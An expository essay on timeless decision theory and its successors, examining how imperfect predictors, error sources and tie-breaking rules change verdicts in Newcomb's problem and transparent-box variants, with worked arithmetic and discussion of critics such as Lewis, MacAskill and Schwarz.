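# Imperfect predictors and tie-breaking rules in timeless decision theory

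## Newcomb's problem, timeless decision theory and what a tie is

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose decisions other parties can predict. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation of the agent. Yudkowsky (2010) proposed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* as a replacement for causal and evidential decision theory, which philosophers had argued over since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. The worked examples mostly assume a predictor who never errs, and one option is usually clearly better than the others.

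In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A Predictor (called Omega in many forum posts) has already forecast the choice and put the million in box B if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent can no longer change what is in the boxes. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

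| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the Predictor is perfect, only the top-left and bottom-right cells can occur. The theories differ on whether and how an agent may use that fact when deciding.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect, which here includes the contents of box B. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The Predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

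Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Box B is certain to be full given one-boxing and empty given two-boxing, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes. But an agent cannot condition on an act to which it assigns probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that an EDT agent who starts out certain of two-boxing will two-box.

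The TDT agent compares the same two figures, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and also one-boxes, but it reaches them by asking what would follow if its decision procedure had one output or the other. TDT and EDT disagree in a medical case. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, which gum protects against. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among non-carriers, 8% and 11% do. Since most chewers carry the gene, chewing is evidence of a higher risk of death, and a simple EDT agent abstains. The TDT agent chews, because no output of its procedure could change who has the gene, and chewing cuts its risk of death by ten percentage points if it is a carrier and by three if it is not. A CDT agent also chews, but it two-boxes, so only the TDT agent both one-boxes and chews.

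Causal theorists often reply that the Predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky answers that a CDT agent who heard about the two problems in advance would bind itself to one-box but would see no reason to bind itself to avoid gum, so the agent itself would treat the cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a predictor could reward any silly rule, for instance by paying only those who choose the alphabetically first act because it comes first. They call such a problem unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent decides, whereas Newcomb's Predictor considers only what the agent will choose. Whether this distinction answers the objection is still disputed, but it identifies the problems for which Yudkowsky built TDT, in which payoffs depend on the agent's decision and on no other feature of the agent.

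### The logical node

All of TDT's additions to CDT depend on one change to the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky introduces the change with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know that they work. You have also heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked it out, so you give each a probability of 50%.

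A ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 isn't worth even ten cents, but on an ordinary causal graph it would be worth $25. Once you know the complete state of both machines and no signal can pass between them, anything you still don't know about one display should be independent of the other. The chance of that pair of results would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

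Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, which nobody observes directly, and drawing an arrow from it to each display. Each display still has a 50% chance of showing either number, but the probability that the two displays differ drops to the chance of a hardware fault. The new node, called a *logical node*, represents the reasoner's ignorance of what a known computation will return. Yudkowsky denies that using it commits anyone to believing that the product exists in a Platonic realm.

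TDT treats the agent's own decision in the same way. Suppose Andy is a person whose mind runs as software. The Predictor copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the experiment, and fills box B or leaves it empty according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A single logical node, the output of Andy's decision computation, has arrows to both the simulated choice and the real one. A CDT agent in Andy's place would imagine changing the real choice without changing the simulated one, which amounts to imagining that 678 × 987 has different answers in different places.

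Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a maximization. In slightly tidied notation, the agent picks the action a with the largest value of

Σₒ U(o) · P(this computation outputs a □→ o),

where o runs over outcomes, U is utility, and the boxed arrow means "if it were that …, then …". To evaluate the arrow, the agent sets the logical node to a and follows the consequences downstream. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives perhaps the shortest comparison of the three theories: they share one expected-utility formula and differ only in what they do to the graph. An EDT agent conditions on the graph as it stands. A CDT agent cuts the arrows leading into its physical act. A TDT agent adds the logical node and makes the cut above that instead.

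A deterministic procedure has only one output, so all but one of the alternatives the agent imagines are logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that the agent can reason about such worlds because it does not yet know which of them are impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory general account of this kind of reasoning exists, and they consider this the main drawback of their later theory relative to CDT. The lack of one matters less in stylized problems, where the description specifies which predictions vary with the agent's decision, which is enough to do the arithmetic.

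### Policies, and the theories that followed

A weakness of TDT is that the agent updates on its observations before it evaluates its possible outputs, so it may discard a branch in which its decision also matters. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) dropped the explicit updating step, and the result became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent disposed to pay ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent disposed to refuse ends with $100 either way. Paying is therefore far better when judged before the toss, but an agent that updates on heads and then compares $0 with $100 will refuse.

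A UDT agent evaluates a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Dai's original post, the algorithm chooses an output for the particular input it receives. A comment under the post imagines a policy in the form of a lookup table with the best output for every possible input. The fuller form of UDT selects the whole table at once. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies to compare. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same thing whatever the Predictor did, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. The two are not equivalent when both boxes are transparent.

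Yudkowsky and Soares replaced TDT with functional decision theory (FDT), which keeps the intervention on a logical node and handles observations as UDT does. On seeing x, an FDT agent intervenes on the node for "what my procedure outputs given x" and keeps the worlds in which it would have seen something else. Their formulas choose single actions, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, and that the choice makes no difference to the dilemmas they treat. With a perfect Predictor and an opaque box B, agents following TDT, UDT and FDT all compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-box.

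### Ties

A tie occurs when two or more options have exactly the same expected utility for whoever is choosing. When the tied options are also the best available, maximizing expected utility doesn't pick out a single act, so a further convention, called a *tie-breaking rule*, is needed to choose among them.

Suppose that box A holds $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, and that the Predictor is perfect. A TDT agent that one-boxes gets the million in box B. If it two-boxes, box B is empty and it gets the million in box A, so the two options are tied. Yudkowsky considers ties only in passing, when he describes Gloria, an imaginary agent who always makes the kind of decision that has the highest expected payoff. He writes that how she breaks ties "is unimportant; let her alphabetize." He is right as far as Gloria's own winnings go, because she gets a million under any tie-breaking rule.

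The same remark would be wrong about a CDT agent. If box A is empty, the CDT agent values both one-boxing and two-boxing at $1,000,000p, so the two options tie for every p. But the Predictor can foresee how the agent will break the tie. If the agent's rule is to take one box when indifferent, box B is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. If its rule is to take both, box B is empty and it gets nothing. The agent's payoff therefore depends entirely on a rule to which it assigns no value. A TDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $0, so it has no tie to break. A tie-breaking rule is harmless to the agent who uses it only if the agent's expected values already include everything that depends on the rule.

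Newcomb's Predictor, as described, follows a fixed instruction and has no preferences, but many predictors in this literature have preferences and can therefore face ties too. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a stranded traveler in the desert and can tell whether the traveler would really pay for a ride after reaching home. Yudkowsky supposes that the driver is purely selfish and would spend $20 on food and gas for the rescue. If the driver foresees a payment of $100, the rescue brings a profit of $80, and the driver stops. If the traveler would pay exactly $20, the driver gains $0 from either rescuing the traveler or driving on. The driver then does equally well under any tie-breaking rule, but the traveler lives if the rule is to help when indifferent and dies if it is to drive on.

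Gloria's alphabetizing is no guide to a case like this. She and the driver each use a rule to pick among outcomes that are equal for themselves, but the driver's outcomes may be very unequal for the person whose conduct the driver has predicted.

### Two senses of "exploited"

Critics of TDT often say that its followers can be exploited, by which they can mean two things. One is that the agent loses resources to another party. If someone foresees that an agent will hand over $1,000 when threatened, makes the threat and collects the money, they have exploited the agent in this sense, even if anybody else would have paid too.

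The other complaint is that the agent does worse than an outsider would have done with the same offer. An outsider is an agent that does not run the decision theory the predictor has simulated. This can happen even if nobody takes money from the agent. Dai gave an example in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega invites a player to submit a program for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Omega's own programs all run TDT. Their input identifies the program the player submitted, but each is equally likely to face that program or another TDT program.

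If the player submits a CDT program, each of Omega's programs calculates that cooperating will earn 5 against another TDT program and 0 against the CDT program, an average of 2.5, while defecting will earn 1 against either. So they cooperate, and the CDT program defects and earns 6. If the player submits a TDT program, all the programs cooperate and the player's program earns 5. No opponent has exploited it, but it earns less than the CDT program would have. The TDT program that meets the CDT program is harmed more directly, since it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection.

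Yudkowsky replied that his claims did not cover this kind of problem, because Omega's programs respond to how the submitted program decides as well as to what it does. He also wondered whether TDT programs might defect against any submitted CDT program to remove the incentive to submit one, and called who moves first in such a standoff an open problem.

He generally expected small imperfections to matter little. In the 2010 paper he writes that, in the cases he discusses, TDT's advice should stay the same when a probability is merely close to 0 or 1, and that a difference as tiny as the one between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0 should rarely affect a choice, "unless the decision problem is one of split hairs." A tie is such a problem, because any difference in value breaks it. With $1,000 in box A and a perfect Predictor, one-boxing leads by $999,000, and a slight chance of error cannot close that gap. With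 $1,000,000 in box A, the two choices are worth the same. If the Predictor errs with probability e, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000(1 − e) and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000(1 + e), so two-boxing is better for every e above zero. Which of TDT's verdicts change when the error rate rises above zero or the tie-breaking rule changes, and who gains or loses as a result?

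## How a predictor's errors enter the calculation

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose that the Predictor is right with the same probability whichever way the agent chooses, and let p now stand for that accuracy, so that p = 1 − e. An agent that one-boxes finds the million with probability p. An agent that two-boxes finds it only when the Predictor has erred, which has probability 1 − p, but it always gets the $1,000 in box A. The two acts are worth:

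- One-boxing: $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: $1,000,000(1 − p) + $1,000

One-boxing therefore leads by $1,000,000(2p − 1) − $1,000, which is positive when p exceeds 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005 each act is worth $500,500 and the agent faces a tie. Every further percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to the lead. Yudkowsky and Soares work the case of a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, where an FDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000. (For an EDT agent they print $999,000 in place of $990,000, which looks like a slip, since the probabilities are the same.)

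In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) generalized this threshold to allow the Predictor to be better at forecasting one choice than the other. He averaged the agent's confidence that the forecast is right if the agent takes the $1,000 with its confidence that the forecast is right if the agent doesn't. Declining the $1,000 has the higher expected value, conditional on the act, when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With these prizes, the threshold is again 0.5005, which Lewis called "not a very high standard of reliability."

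The condition is easier to use as a difference. Let q₁ be the probability that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, and q₂ the probability that it forecasts one-boxing given that the agent two-boxes. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q₁ and two-boxing $1,000,000q₂ + $1,000, so one-boxing is better when

q₁ − q₂ > 0.001.

This is Lewis's condition rearranged, because the two accuracies he averaged are q₁ and 1 − q₂. Call q₁ − q₂ the gap.

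The gap can be large enough to favor one-boxing even when the Predictor is usually wrong about one-boxers. If it forecasts one-boxing for only 1% of one-boxers and for no two-boxers, one-boxing is worth $10,000 on average and two-boxing $1,000. The gap can also be zero when the Predictor is usually right. If 95% of a town's residents one-box and the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, it is right 95% of the time, but a resident who takes both boxes gets an extra $1,000 at no risk.

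The required gap grows with the prize in box A. If box A holds $100,000, the gap must exceed 0.1, so a Predictor that is equally accurate about both choices must be right more than 55% of the time. If box A holds $1,000,000, the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A perfect Predictor has a gap of exactly 1, which produces the tie described earlier. In the standard problem, the tie occurs at an accuracy of 50.05%, far below the accuracies people usually discuss.

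Lewis would have taken both boxes however reliable the Predictor was. He offered the threshold as the point at which two conceptions of rationality begin to disagree. EDT, CDT and TDT agents can all use the inequality, but they put different probabilities into it. An EDT agent uses probabilities conditional on its act. A CDT agent holds the contents of box B fixed, so its q₁ and q₂ are equal and the gap between them is always zero. A TDT agent uses the probabilities that follow from setting its logical node to one output or the other, so its gap includes only the part of the correlation between choice and forecast that arises through its decision procedure.

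Lewis remarked that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, and that such a replica might well be reliable enough to create a Newcomb problem. An EDT agent needs to know only how often the two people choose alike, but a TDT agent also needs to know why they do.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a Predictor runs a faithful simulation of the agent with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Box B is full with probability r + (1 − r)/2 if the agent's procedure outputs one-boxing, and (1 − r)/2 if it outputs two-boxing, a difference of r. An accuracy of 80% requires r = 0.6, which makes one-boxing worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. TDT and EDT agents agree on both figures, and both one-box. The two choices tie for a TDT agent at r = 0.001, when the Predictor simulates only one agent in a thousand. These calculations assume the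 agent doesn't know whether the simulation or the coin decided. If it learns that the coin did, it takes both boxes, because its choice no longer affects the probability that box B is full.

Alternatively, the Predictor might simulate every agent correctly but send its prediction to the person filling the boxes over a faulty line, which reverses it with probability e. Yudkowsky and Soares model their 99% Predictor much like this, with a separate node for whether the prediction is accurate. The gap is 1 − 2e, so at e = 0.2 it is 0.6, and the two acts are again worth $800,000 and $201,000. With opaque boxes, the agent has no reason to care whether it faces the coin or the faulty line, because tossing a fair coin 40% of the time has the same effect as reversing the prediction 20% of the time.

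As the errors get worse, a coin can only weaken the forecast, but a line that reverses more than half its messages makes the gap negative. At e = 1 the announced forecast is always wrong, so box B is full exactly when the agent's procedure outputs two-boxing, and a TDT agent takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000. A line can also have a different error rate for each message. If it turns "fill" into "leave empty" with probability a, and "leave empty" into "fill" with probability b, the gap is 1 − a − b, and a TDT agent one-boxes as long as a + b is below 0.999.

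Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model, or an agent that isn't deterministic, weakens the dependence between forecast and choice without eliminating it. But noise on the agent's side can leave the forecast's dependence on the agent's decision procedure intact. If the agent's hand does the opposite of what the procedure outputs 20% of the time, and the Predictor simulates the procedure without these slips, the forecast matches the act only 80% of the time, but box B is full whenever the procedure outputs one-boxing. Outputting one-boxing is then worth $1,000,200 on average, including the extra $1,000 the agent gets when its hand slips, and outputting two-boxing is worth $800. One-boxing's advantage is $999,400, compared with $599,000 when the same error rate comes from a coin or a faulty line.

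Basing the prediction on a trait changes the verdict itself. Suppose half the population carries a gene, 80% of carriers one-box, and 80% of non-carriers two-box. The Predictor tests for the gene, fills box B for carriers, and does nothing else. Nobody knows whether they carry the gene. By Bayes' rule, 80% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers are carriers, so this Predictor is also right 80% of the time.

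| Source of the 80% accuracy | EDT: one-box / two-box | TDT: one-box / two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation 60% of the time, coin toss otherwise | $800,000 / $201,000 | $800,000 / $201,000 |
| Test for a gene | $800,000 / $201,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |

An EDT agent one-boxes in both cases. A TDT agent one-boxes for the simulator and two-boxes for the gene test, because no output of its procedure could change its genes. TDT gives the better advice on the gene test, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether or not the agent carries the gene. Carriers get $1,000,000 if they one-box and $1,001,000 if they two-box, while non-carriers get $0 and $1,000 respectively. One-boxers are richer on average only because more of them are carriers.

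The gene test has the same structure as the chewing-gum case and the better-known smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Some evidential theorists defend EDT in such cases by arguing that an agent can notice its inclination before it chooses, and that the choice then gives no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent following a version of EDT built on this "tickle defense" smokes, but also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

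In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the case for FDT is undermined by Predictors that do better than chance without running anyone's algorithm. Perhaps the Predictor knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or knows how you have acted before. Perhaps it has painted the transparent box your favorite color because you will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, he argues, an FDT agent would treat these as mere correlations and two-box, although the intuition in favor of one-boxing motivated the theory. He reports Abram Demski's suggestion that Yudkowsky and Soares could simply accept two-boxing in such cases, but replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the Predictor used a simulation.

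The gene test shows that MacAskill is right that, for a given accuracy, a TDT agent's choice depends on how the Predictor works, but his examples don't all support this equally well. People usually know whether they are Scottish. If a Scot also knows that the Predictor looks only at nationality, she already knows that box B is full, and an EDT agent in her position would two-box too. A record of past behavior gives a TDT agent reason to one-box if it lists how the same procedure decided earlier Newcomb problems, because those decisions were outputs of the same logical node. A record of what the agent ate for breakfast gives no such reason.

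A predictor's accuracy may also vary with the agent's algorithm. The forum post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* objects that it is usually implausible to model an imperfect predictor as perfect some of the time and random otherwise, since real predictors won't be equally accurate with every algorithm. The post adds that even a predictor that knows an agent's source code perfectly is unlikely to know exactly what the agent has observed.

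Suppose, for example, that a Predictor can simulate short programs perfectly but runs out of time on long ones, and assumes that every long program two-boxes. An agent running a long TDT program has a gap of zero, because the Predictor would make the same prediction whichever choice the agent made. The agent therefore two-boxes and gets $1,000. If all the other long programs also two-box, the Predictor has a perfect record with both one-boxers and two-boxers, even though this agent would gain nothing by one-boxing.

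In a less extreme case, suppose the Predictor is right about short programs 99% of the time and about long ones 60% of the time. Both kinds should one-box, since $990,000 beats $11,000 and $600,000 beats $401,000. But the long program's expected payoff is $390,000 lower than the short one's, and no choice of box can make up the difference. An agent that could pick its program before the forecast would do better to pick the one that is easier to predict. This supports the post's wider concern that the best algorithm may depend on things other than how well it handles the problems TDT was built for. Strictly, such a game is outside the class of games in which payoffs depend only on what the agent decides.

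The objection does not affect the threshold, which does not depend on a uniform success rate. A TDT agent needs q₁ and q₂ for its own procedure, and with the usual prizes it needs only to be confident that they differ by more than a thousandth. The agent can't infer this difference from the Predictor's published record, which averages over other people's algorithms.

### The discontinuity objection

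If the mechanism matters, changing it gradually must change the verdict at some point. MacAskill finds this implausible because he sees no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. In his example, a physical process S, similar to the lesion, inclines people to one-box and also leads to money in box B. An FDT agent two-boxes. Now suppose that another person inspects S and puts the money in the box if S will make the agent one-box. That person is making a prediction, so an FDT adherent will presumably switch to one-boxing. MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through a person.

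On the analysis above, adding a person who only inspects S makes no difference. She is in the same position as the gene tester, and a TDT agent can two-box before and after she appears. MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. He imagines a series of cases in which S becomes more complicated and agent-like until it resembles a full Predictor. Because a TDT agent's choice depends on the mechanism, a tiny physical change at some point in the series must switch it from two-boxing to one-boxing. An EDT agent one-boxes throughout, since the accuracy can stay at 80%, and a CDT agent two-boxes throughout.

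Any agent that maximizes expected utility switches sharply when one option overtakes another in value, so a sharp switch is not in itself a defect. A CDT agent, for example, can switch when its causal beliefs change gradually. Suppose it assigns probability c to the hypothesis that someone will watch its choice and then fill box B only if it one-boxes. One-boxing gains $1,000,000c in expectation and costs $1,000, so the agent changes its act as c passes 0.001. The objection has force only if an FDT agent's switch is different, either because it happens at an arbitrary point or because one option's value jumps past the other's instead of crossing it gradually.

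In July 2026 a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT answered MacAskill with a version named pragmatic FDT. It avoids the question of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, which MacAskill believes has no factual answer. MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one would not. It might be computing something different, or the same thing in another notation. Pragmatic FDT requires only that some relabeling (an isomorphism) makes the two calculators match on the inputs and outputs that bear on the decision.

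The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent works out what a CDT agent would do and the expected utility of doing it. This is the baseline.
2. It looks for probable isomorphisms between its own decision process and other parts of the world. It can compare code, feed both processes many inputs in search of one that makes them diverge, or run randomized trials on a supposed predictor to check that it isn't relying on a gene.
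3. For each candidate, it finds the response with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that the matching process responds in the same way. It gives this assumption a probability q. With probability 1 − q the world ignores its choice, as a CDT agent would assume.
4. It adopts the best response that beats the baseline. If none does, it takes the CDT act.

The arithmetic for a perfect simulator is the same as for the Predictor with the coin, except that q measures the agent's doubt about the link, whereas r measured how often the Predictor ran the simulation.

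Under this proposal, the verdict may switch more than once as predictors become more sophisticated. If the Predictor goes by nationality alone, the agent two-boxes. A Scot who realizes this gets the best possible result, $1,001,000, because the Predictor expects her to one-box. If the predictor is a perceptive person with a good sense of who will do what, the agent usually two-boxes and the predictor usually foresees it. If the predictor actually simulates the agent, the agent one-boxes. But an agent that can detect when it is inside a simulation can one-box there and two-box in reality, so the verdict changes back to two-boxing.

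Applying the threshold to two of these steps makes one of them look doubtful. Against a perceptive person, one-boxing is worth more if the gap exceeds 0.001. If she forecasts one-boxing for 51% of the agents whose deliberation ends in one-boxing and 49% of those whose deliberation ends in two-boxing, and this difference comes from reading their deliberation, one-boxing is worth $19,000 more. The agent should two-box only if her hunches come almost entirely from features that its deliberation can't change, such as an accent or a nervous manner. Now suppose the sharp agent spots a simulation with probability d and never mistakes reality for one. Its conditional policy is worth $1,000,000d + $1,000, while plain one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so it must spot more than 99.9% of simulations for the conditional policy to be worth more.

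### Whether the expected value jumps

To test the reply, suppose a Predictor uses one of two methods, each 80% accurate. With probability q it runs a noisy simulation, and with probability 1 − q it tests for the gene that half the population carries. The agent knows q but not which method the Predictor uses. For a TDT agent, the expected value of one-boxing is $500,000 + $300,000q, and the expected value of two-boxing is $501,000 − $300,000q.

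| Probability of simulation (q) | One-box | Two-box | TDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two-box |
| 1/600 | $500,500 | $500,500 | Tie |
| 1% | $503,000 | $498,000 | One-box |
| 100% | $800,000 | $201,000 | One-box |

The chosen act changes abruptly at q = 1/600, but the expected value of the best available act changes smoothly as q increases, falling from $501,000 to $500,500 at the switch and then rising to $800,000. Near the switch, the choice makes little difference. At q = 0.2%, for example, the wrong act loses $200 in expectation. A tie-breaking rule is needed only at exactly q = 1/600, where the agent calculates that both acts have the same expected value. The switch also happens at a very low q. An agent that is 99% sure it faces only a gene test should still one-box, because the remaining 1% is six times the probability required.

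Read literally, the last step of pragmatic FDT slightly weakens this result, because it compares the best response with a CDT baseline that ignores the link. If the CDT agent gives box B an even chance of being full, the baseline is $501,000 whatever q is, and one-boxing doesn't beat it until q exceeds 1/300. At q = 1/300, two-boxing is worth only $500,000 once the agent allows for the link, so the agent doesn't switch until one-boxing is already worth $1,000 more. Comparing both acts with the same value of q removes the discrepancy.

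The smooth crossing also depends on q taking intermediate values. If an agent knows everything about the physical process in front of it, and that process either does or does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, then q is 0 in one of MacAskill's cases and 1 in the next. One-boxing goes from being worth $1,000 less than two-boxing to being worth $599,000 more, with no tie in between. The agent's uncertainty can explain why it never experiences such a jump, but MacAskill asked whether a tiny physical difference could make so large a difference to what the agent ought to do.

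A full answer would have to treat dependence as a matter of degree and give a rule for measuring it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for calculating how probable an outcome would be if FDT had a different output. Nobody has said what q₁ and q₂ are for a process halfway between a lesion and a Predictor, so we can't use the inequality to find where the switch should come.

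## Transparent boxes and the branch that never occurs

With an opaque box B, the agent chooses without knowing the forecast. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses, so its policy must specify a choice for a full box and a choice for an empty one. The Predictor also needs more exact instructions, because it has to forecast how the agent would respond to the contents of box B, and those contents depend on the forecast.

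Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, uses a rule from his earlier book *Good and Real*. The Predictor simulates the agent standing in front of a full box B. If the simulated agent takes only box B, the Predictor puts in the million, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. It never checks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

A simpler instruction, to fill box B if and only if the agent will end up one-boxing, cannot work for every agent. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, gives the counterexample of an agent that takes both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. Whether the predictor forecasts one-boxing or two-boxing, this agent does the opposite. Drescher's rule still works for this agent, which gets an empty box, takes it and leaves with nothing.

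The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls the four possible policies the one-boxer, the conformist, the rebel and the two-boxer. The last column assumes a 1% chance that the Predictor does the opposite of what its rule requires, whatever the agent's policy.

| Policy | If B is full | If B is empty | Perfect Predictor | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
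| Conformist | One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Rebel | Two-box | One-box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two-boxer | Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With a perfect Predictor, the one-boxer and the conformist tie at $1,000,000. They would act differently only in front of an empty box, and neither of them ever sees one. The agent can break this tie however it likes, because the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect any payoff.

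Any chance of wrongly finding box B empty breaks the tie. At a 1% error rate, the one-boxer finds B empty one time in a hundred and leaves with nothing, while the conformist takes the $1,000 from box A. The conformist therefore gains an average of $10 over the one-boxer, or $1,000e at an error rate of e. This advantage shrinks as the Predictor improves but disappears only when the error rate is zero. An agent that isn't certain the error rate is zero should therefore plan to take both boxes if B is empty.

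The conformist also does better than the two-boxer as long as the Predictor is right more than about 50.025% of the time. This threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05% for opaque boxes because the conformist gives up the $1,000 only when box B is full.

The direction of the errors also matters. Let a be the probability that the Predictor leaves the box empty when its rule says to fill it, and b the probability that it fills the box when its rule says to leave it empty. The conformist's lead over the one-boxer is $1,000a, so they remain tied if the Predictor errs only by filling boxes it should leave empty. A two-boxer sees a full box only through an error of the second kind, with probability b.

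Watching people play reveals only b errors. In Arbital's version, Omega has been right a couple of dozen times, meaning everyone who saw a full box B took it alone. Some people who saw an empty box indignantly insisted that they would have one-boxed. According to the entry, they are probably wrong, given Omega's accuracy in the cases anyone can check. That inference assumes that a is about as small as b, but the record of full boxes gives no direct evidence for this.

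### What an updating agent sees

Suppose an EDT agent sees a full box B. Let t be the probability, before it looked, that it would take both boxes on seeing B full. The probability that B is full and the agent takes both is then tb, and the conditional expected value of two-boxing is

$1,001,000 × tb/tb.

For any positive t and b, the fraction equals 1, so two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If b is zero, the fraction is 0/0 and the value of two-boxing is undefined. Arbital gives Omega 99% accuracy to avoid this problem, which it calls "conditioning on a visible impossibility."

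The gain from two-boxing is therefore undefined at zero error and $1,000 at any nonzero error rate, even one in a billion, because the agent can already see the million. The EDT agent takes both boxes, and the Predictor usually foresees this, so at 1% error the agent averages $11,000.

A CDT agent holds the contents of box B fixed and calculates that two-boxing gains it $1,000 at every error rate, so it never has to deal with an undefined value. It does this even when the error rate is zero and one of the outcomes it imagines cannot occur. Evidential theorists have long asked causal theorists why they aren't rich, since EDT agents get the million in the standard problem. Arbital points out that in the transparent version both theories recommend two-boxing, and agents who follow either one end up poor.

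Schwarz thinks two-boxing is right here because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing. Most two-boxers leave with $1,000 while almost all one-boxers leave with a million, but he doesn't count that as evidence that two-boxing is irrational. He and the defenders of FDT agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it adds to the money in view or by how well agents with that policy do. Prediction errors don't settle this, but they make Schwarz's comparison easier to state, because some agents take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

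CDT and EDT agents could get the million if they could bind themselves before seeing the boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes a deposit of $1,001 that the agent gets back only if it one-boxes. Two-boxing in front of a full box would then leave the agent a dollar worse off than one-boxing. But an EDT agent that treats its later choice as still open calculates that one-boxing brings $1,000,000 with or without the deposit, so even the smallest fee for making the deposit would lead it to decline. If the agent instead predicts its own later behavior, it compares $1,000,000 with the deposit to $1,000 without it, and makes the deposit.

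The original TDT also updates on what the agent sees, but according to Arbital a TDT agent one-boxes in front of a full box. The box is downstream of the logical node for what the agent's procedure outputs on seeing a full box. If the agent supposes that this output is "take both," it recalculates everything downstream, including the box it is looking at, and concludes that the box would have been empty, so it never counts the $1,000 as a gain. This agrees with Yudkowsky's claim in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT solves Parfit's hitchhiker problem, in which CDT and EDT agents both lose. A traveler who has already reached home is in much the same position as an agent looking at a full box.

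Arbital adds that updating TDT doesn't get the best score on such problems in general and merely happens to do so on this one. Working through the case of an imperfect Predictor shows how narrowly it succeeds. There are two ways the box could have come to be full. Either the agent's procedure outputs one-boxing and the Predictor was right, or the procedure outputs two-boxing and the Predictor erred. In Judea Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky extended to build TDT, the agent first updates on the evidence, then sets the node, then recalculates what lies downstream. Let c be the agent's probability, after seeing the full box, that the Predictor was right. The two acts are worth:

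- One-boxing: $1,000,000c
- Two-boxing: $1,000,000(1 − c) + $1,000

One-boxing is better if c is above 0.5005, but c depends on how likely the agent initially thought it was to one-box. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that gave itself an even chance has a c of 99%, so it compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. If it gave itself only one chance in 200, an error becomes the more likely explanation for the full box, and c falls to about 33%. One-boxing is then worth about $332,000 and two-boxing about $669,000, so the agent takes both boxes. The switch comes when its initial probability of one-boxing is about 1%, roughly equal to the error rate. With a perfect Predictor, the forecast is always right, so c is 1 and the problem disappears.

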